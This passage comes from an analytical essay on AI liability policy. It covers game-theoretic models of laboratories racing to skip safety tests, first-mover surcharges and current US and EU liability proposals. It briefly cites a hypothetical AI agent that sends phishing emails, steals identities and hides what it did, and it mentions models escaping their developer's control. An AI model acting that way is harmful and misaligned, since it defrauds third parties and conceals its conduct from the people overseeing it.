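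Competition might lead the private auditors to relax their standards. Ball answers that the commission could shut down a negligent auditor, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid the auditor that its careless rival preferred. He calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it because careful developers would suffer too.

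### Gans's model of staged access

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds a case in which partial liability is better than full liability. A bank and an attacker both use an AI model to search the bank's software for weaknesses. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to break in. The developer can give the bank access first, so that it has time to make repairs before an attack begins. Liability affects how hard the bank works during that time.

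More liability leads the bank to make more repairs, but the attacker expects this and hurries to strike before the weaknesses disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend 3 more units on defence. This would prevent 5 units of expected harm if the attacker didn't react, but the attacker's haste adds 3 units back. The bank then spends 3 units to prevent 2 units of harm, so half liability is better.

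A longer head start favours higher liability, because the bank can work on its weaknesses before the attacker gets access. If the bank has few weaknesses initially, a long enough head start makes full liability best. But a head start also makes everyone else wait for a useful model, and the cost of that delay can favour a shorter head start with partial liability. Depending on the costs, the best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone immediately.

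Gans's result doesn't support partial liability for developers that might race, because the liability in his model affects the bank's repairs. In both problems, though, the effect of liability depends on how an opponent reacts. The attacker's reaction can make partial liability the best choice in Gans's model, while B's reaction makes it the worst choice in the valley.

Staged access itself could make racing less attractive. If A had to give defenders a head start before its general release, it would lose part of its lead over B. If this lowered A's payoff for racing alone from 9 to 7.5, A would gain only 2.5 by starting, and the valley would run from 2 to 2.5 instead of 2 to 4.

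### Charging the first mover more

The valley exists because liability that rises equally for both laboratories stops B from matching A before it stops A from starting. A legislature could instead make the first mover pay more for any harm its model causes, or make those who match it pay less. A gets 5 units if nobody races, so it starts only if starting yields more than 5.

| First mover's bill | Matching rival's bill | B's response if A starts | A's payoff from starting |
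|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Keeps testing | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | Keeps testing | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Matches | 1 |

Both changes remove A's reason to start. Doubling the first mover's bill is just enough to remove the whole valley. If the ordinary bill is above 2, the doubled bill is above 4 and A is better off testing. If the ordinary bill is below 2, B matches. With a 50 percent surcharge, A would still start when the ordinary bill was between 2 and about 2.7.

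A surcharge also helps when the laboratories distrust each other. In the earlier example, a laboratory that responded late to a race lost half a unit, so A might start because it feared that B was about to. If the first mover must pay more than half a unit extra, A is better off waiting even if it is certain that B will start.

But matching still costs B little when the ordinary bill is low. At an ordinary bill of 1, the surcharge raises A's bill to 2, and B still matches. If A starts anyway, perhaps because it wrongly expects B to hold back, both laboratories race and the expected harm is 12 units instead of 6. If they can't see each other, both race as before. Lowering the matching rival's bill has the same drawback at every level of the ordinary bill, so the surcharge is the safer of the two changes.

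A court would also have to establish who started the race, and real races may not begin with one clear decision. Suppose company A shortens its tests from twelve weeks to ten, company B hears of it and cuts its own to six, and A then drops its remaining tests. Each could plausibly blame the other. The surcharge would give both a reason to hide or backdate their decisions, so the court would need dated records from someone outside the companies. It could more simply ask whether the rival was still doing its full tests when the defendant released its model, but it would need reliable records for that too.

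Negligence law already treats the first mover somewhat more harshly, since a laboratory that drops its tests after its rivals have can cite the new industry custom in its defense. This works more like a discount for laboratories that match an unsafe move than a surcharge on the one that moves first, so it would do little to contain a race that had begun.

Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil rejected a broader version of the idea, in which the first laboratory would pay for the harm that follows when others speed up. He thought this would be neither appropriate nor feasible. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of Meta, which plausibly helped competitors catch up by publishing its Llama 3.1 model. If a leading laboratory then rushed out a product that hurt someone, the victim could not plausibly sue Meta.

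A surcharge on the first mover's own accidents avoids this long chain of causes, but it covers less, because A pays nothing extra if it starts the race and B's model does the damage. Doubling the damages also doesn't help if A can't pay them. If A has only 30 units at stake, the surcharge could deter it only if A also had to buy insurance that covered the doubled damages and cost more when A skipped its tests.

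## How has the policy debate treated liability as a deterrent?

Politicians who want AI companies to pay for harm usually argue that the threat of damages will make the companies more careful. Some add that it will stop companies from rushing products to market, which comes closer to deterring the first unsafe move. They tend to consider one company at a time. The main disputes are about who should pay, how much, and whether courts and legislatures know enough to decide.

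### California and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. Because the penalty depended on the cost of training rather than the danger, a first violation involving a $100 million model would have led to a penalty of at most $10 million, although a court could also have awarded damages.

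Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that bad actors should face severe consequences.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal did not affect the stricter product liability rules that the European Union had already adopted.

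Neither decision turned on whether liability deters.

### Proposals since 2025

Most of the later proposals are American. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, and any of its bills still pending when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Who is liable | What makes them liable | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S0358 | Developers | A model does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it | In a state senate committee, June 2025 |
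| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and sometimes companies that deploy AI | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn) | Developers and deployers | Failing in a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Developers: no reasonable safeguards against hacking that they had reason to know an agent could do. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Announced October 2026 |
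| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | A system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

Weil, who helped to design the Rhode Island proposal (S0358), gives an example in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). A user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Under S0358, they would only have to show that a person who did the same thing would be liable and that the user was innocent. If a claim depends on intent, the court would presume that the model had whatever intent a jury would infer from the same conduct in a person. The developer could try to rebut this presumption.

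Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would apply a similar test nationwide. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would not override state law, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that Trahan plans to introduce legislation on companies' legal responsibility in the new Congress, along with a requirement that independent experts evaluate leading models.

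The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products. A developer that sold a system with an unreasonably dangerous defect would be strictly liable, even if it had taken all possible care. The liability provisions set no cap on damages and cover physical, financial and emotional losses. The Act's definition of design includes testing, so a laboratory that skipped its tests could be liable for careless design. But a victim would normally have to show that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the system. Like existing product liability law, the Act would therefore apply poorly to the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests.

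The Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model law that would impose strict liability and go further than the Act on contracts by voiding any that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. Such rules would make it harder for laboratories to shift damages onto customers. In the earlier example, shifting damages in this way moved both laboratories into the valley.

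Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would also move AI towards product liability. It would override some state AI laws while letting states offer greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn presents it chiefly as a way to protect children from sexual abuse material and from chatbots that encourage suicide. The statement of intent in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) repeats a finding of the AI LEAD Act almost word for word. The Vermont bill's last recorded step was referral to a committee in January 2026.

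Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower, covering only hacking, but it adds criminal penalties. According to MeriTalk, Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. Prison can deter people whose company could never pay the damages. In the running example, a laboratory with 30 units at stake never faces an expected bill above 3 units, while starting a race alone gains it 4. It would hold back if its executives valued avoiding the risk of prison at more than 1 unit. The Act would also cover developers that merely had reason to know what their agents could do, which weakens their incentive to avoid finding out.

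### What the government and the AI companies want

The Trump administration also supports liability, but as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new safety regulation. Legal experts told her that those laws may be too weak. Few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by an AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. At the middle estimate for a large cyberattack, Laboratory A's expected liability under existing law is about 0.3 units, far too low to deter it from racing alone.

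OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for critical harms. Such a limit might change little for the largest disasters, since even a wealthy developer would probably pay for less than 1 percent of the harm anyway. It would matter more for harms the developer could afford to pay for. Its effect on a race would also depend on whether a developer that skipped its tests kept the protection.

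Anthropic began circulating a draft bill in October 2026. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish the results, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists these duties but no new right to compensation. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

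An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's draft law would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft's testing duty would apply before any accident, so it could make the first unsafe move illegal. Blocking a model would be much harder. For example, the government could not block a model with a 10 percent chance of doing $500 million in damage, no matter how many tests its developer had skipped.

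The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal in the House of Representatives.

### Is it too early for liability?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that relying heavily on tort law would be premature because safety practices are still changing and judges without technical expertise could unintentionally shape the technology. States may also lack the staff to enforce new laws consistently. He expects smaller companies to suffer most, because startups may not be able to keep up with dozens of different state laws without the compliance departments that large laboratories have. Companies might also focus on paperwork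 rather than safety. Frazier wants Congress to set uniform rules instead.

Weil replied eight days later. He agrees that governments know little about managing AI risk, but he thinks this favours liability, as he argued on AXRP. He adds that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a legislature would have to settle that disagreement before it could write a good safety rule. Under liability, a company whose systems do more harm pays more, even if nobody agreed beforehand on the size of the risk.

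Weil also thinks Frazier exaggerates the problem of differing state laws. Strict liability does not require a company to follow particular steps, so there are no required steps to vary from state to state. This answers the complaint about compliance well but is less convincing about damages. In the earlier jury example, the company paid anything from nothing to $88,000 for the same accident, depending on how the state divided damages. A startup would also have to pay its lawyers even when it won.

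Small developers are also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe, so a liability rule can burden a startup and still fail to deter it from taking a very large risk. Exempting small developers would reduce the burden but weaken deterrence further. Compulsory insurance would strengthen deterrence but increase the burden.

When Frazier wrote, the House had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, which the Senate later removed. Weil warned that if Congress blocked state rules, it would probably not replace them. Sixteen months later there was still no federal AI law, which supports his warning. But Weil also sees a case for federal liability rules, which could be more consistent and be combined with insurance and testing requirements.

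### Protection from lawsuits in return for standards

Ball doubts that developers can avoid liability by resisting new laws. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he argues that courts could impose it without new legislation, because tort law applies unless a statute says otherwise. He considers fighting for the status quo the riskiest course for the industry and would rather negotiate a deal in which developers could gain protection from lawsuits by accepting a regulator's standards or meeting best practices set by the industry.

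He argues for protection partly by pointing out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and the internet all developed under some limit on liability. He also fears that ordinary tort law could end the rapid growth of software. However, vaccines and rocket launches also needed government permission. They show that innovation can thrive when approval replaces some liability, but they don't show that it needs protection from both.

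Ball's more experimental proposal is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers. A florist using an agent for routine work might get generous cover, while a hospital would bear more of the risk. Developers that took part would in return be protected from tort claims. This could suit customers, who would know in advance what they could recover.

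Contracts are less suitable for people who are not party to them. A reader commented under the essay that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for such people and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much these people receive, which is much the same question that liability law has to answer.

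Ball does not offer the contracts as a solution to catastrophes. He argues that liability alone gives companies a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. This is his most important argument against relying on damages to deter a dangerous race. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are one possible reply, since managers could expect to face those damages even if a disaster seemed remote. Ball suggests collective insurance like that of the nuclear industry, or technical standards aimed at catastrophic risk.

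### Developers or users?

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, asks lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI and not to regulate how companies develop it. When a user prompts a model to produce something unlawful, courts would presume that the user is liable unless the developer was clearly responsible. The guide also proposes that lawmakers consider capping damages and that each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. a16z invests in AI startups, so it has a financial stake in the liability rules. It presents its long-term investments as a reason to want public trust in AI.

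The firm's best argument is that developers might restrict their models too much to avoid liability for what users do. A developer could make a model refuse whole categories of requests, answer vaguely or accept only fixed forms of prompt. This might prevent a few crimes but also block a great many useful answers. Large companies could also survive years of lawsuits that would ruin a startup, so heavy liability might leave fewer competitors. These concerns are strongest when a user deliberately evades reasonable safeguards.

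The arguments for holding users responsible are weaker when nobody asked for the harm. In Weil's phishing example, the user wanted a legitimate business, so a presumption that users are responsible would lead the victims to seek compensation from the wrong person. a16z would let courts depart from the presumption when the developer was clearly responsible, but its example is a product intentionally designed to do wrong. A developer that releases an untested agent has no such intention, so the presumption could protect the developer that makes the first unsafe move.

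Caps have a similar drawback. They make insurance cheaper, as a16z notes, but they take effect when the harm is large, and developers already pay the smallest share of large harms. Making each defendant pay only for its own fault nearly halved the company's payment in the jury example, where the user had no money. a16z calls this fair to startups that contributed little to an accident, but it leaves the victim to bear the part that the user cannot pay.

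Another of its proposals could improve deterrence. A developer that promptly reported a failure to a federal agency would receive legal protection for the report, and investing in safeguards against misuse would not increase the developer's liability. This addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid looking for dangers because their findings could help victims in court. The protection would have to cover only the report, not the accident, or a company could avoid liability for an accident by reporting it.

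Both a16z and Weil prefer to act after harm has happened. They disagree about who should then pay, and about whether the sum should be large enough to change what developers build.

### The argument about foreign competition

The general objection to liability is that it would slow American developers while foreign ones carried on. Many Republicans in Congress have stressed the need to stay competitive with China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and Trump argues that new restrictions could hold back American technology. Frazier makes a narrower version of this argument, that fifty different sets of state rules would endanger the country's lead.

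Whether this makes a race more likely depends on how the foreign developer would respond. Suppose Laboratory A is American and Laboratory B is foreign, with the same payoffs as before. Their expected liability bills now differ because American courts may be unable to make B pay.

| A's expected bill | B's expected bill | If each can see the other | If neither can see the other |
|---|---|---|---|
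| 0 | 0 | Nobody starts | Both race |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody starts | Both race |
| 3 | 0 | B starts and A keeps testing | Only B races |
| 6 | 0 | B starts and A keeps testing | Only B races |
| 6 | 3 | B starts and A keeps testing | Only B races |
| 6 | 5 | Nobody starts | Nobody races |

If the laboratories can see each other, the objection is serious once A's expected bill is above 2. B was holding back because it expected A to match it. Domestic liability removes that threat, so B starts a race it would otherwise have avoided. Raising A's liability further does not help, because the problem is the gap in liability between the two laboratories. A small increase from today's level would not start a race, since A would still match B.

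People who say that China will race whatever America does are making a different assumption, which fits the last column. On this assumption, liability for A does not cause the foreign developer to race. It reduces the number of racers from two to one and the expected harm from 12 units to 6. But A loses the lead, and its payoff falls from 4 units to 2. The loss to the United States could be larger if a foreign lead had military consequences, which the example leaves out.

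The objection also assumes that liability applies only to domestic companies, but tort law can apply to anyone who sells in a country, wherever they are based. Under the AI LEAD Act, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. If a court still could not reach the developer, a company that deployed its system could be liable in its place. American businesses would then have a reason to avoid developers that could not be sued.

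This might not be enough to deter B. In the example, B's expected harm is 6 units, so victims would have to recover more than two thirds of it to remove B's reason to start. If half of the harm happened in the United States and victims there recovered everything, B would expect to pay only 3 units. A foreign company with no American customers or assets could ignore an American judgment.

A foreign rival might also slow down when the leader does. In Gan's model, the other two laboratories slowed somewhat when one did. A rival that depends on copying the leader's published work would then have less to copy. These responses are as uncertain as the acceleration that critics of liability fear, and a model of three similar companies is weak evidence of how a government might react.

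### First moves and middling liability

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act come closest to discussing a race. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that companies now prefer getting products to market quickly to designing them safely, and that liability would reverse that preference. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, likewise contrasts safe design with rushing. But a company can rush because it wants to get ahead or because a rival is already ahead. The sponsors do not distinguish between these decisions, although deterring each may require a different amount of liability.

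At a Senate hearing, Hawley predicted that developers who expected to be liable would take more care over how they developed and trained their agents. Weil's argument in *The Case for AI Liability* also concerns care, and relies on the standard result for a company without rivals. In these essays, Weil, Frazier, Ball and a16z do not consider how liability would change a rival's response to the first unsafe move.

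Frazier and a16z also do not discuss a middle range of liability that backfires. Both warn about too much liability, and a16z adds that it could keep safer products off the market. a16z describes good policy as walking a tightrope between immunity and excessive punishment. This image makes moderate liability look safe, but it is the dangerous amount in the liability valley.

Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies because he does not want them to collude or write their own rules. If laboratories A and B each expect a bill of 3, both could gain from an enforceable agreement to test, but antitrust law might prevent it. An exemption limited to safety testing could permit the agreement without letting them fix prices, though someone would have to check that they stayed within its limits.

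Moderate liability is also a likely political outcome. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a new liability law would need at least four Republican votes, and overriding a presidential veto would take eleven. To win those votes, supporters would probably have to accept caps, exemptions or protection for developers that meet a standard.

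Suppose each laboratory's expected liability is 0.3 units under current law and would be 5 under a new proposal. To win enough votes, the sponsors accept a cap and a limit on shared damages that together reduce it to 2.5. If each laboratory can see the other's decision, neither starts a race under current law or the original proposal, but one does under the compromise. If they cannot, the compromise is an improvement, because both would have raced under current law. A legislator choosing between these laws would need to know both how much developers would pay and how quickly they learn of each other's decisions.
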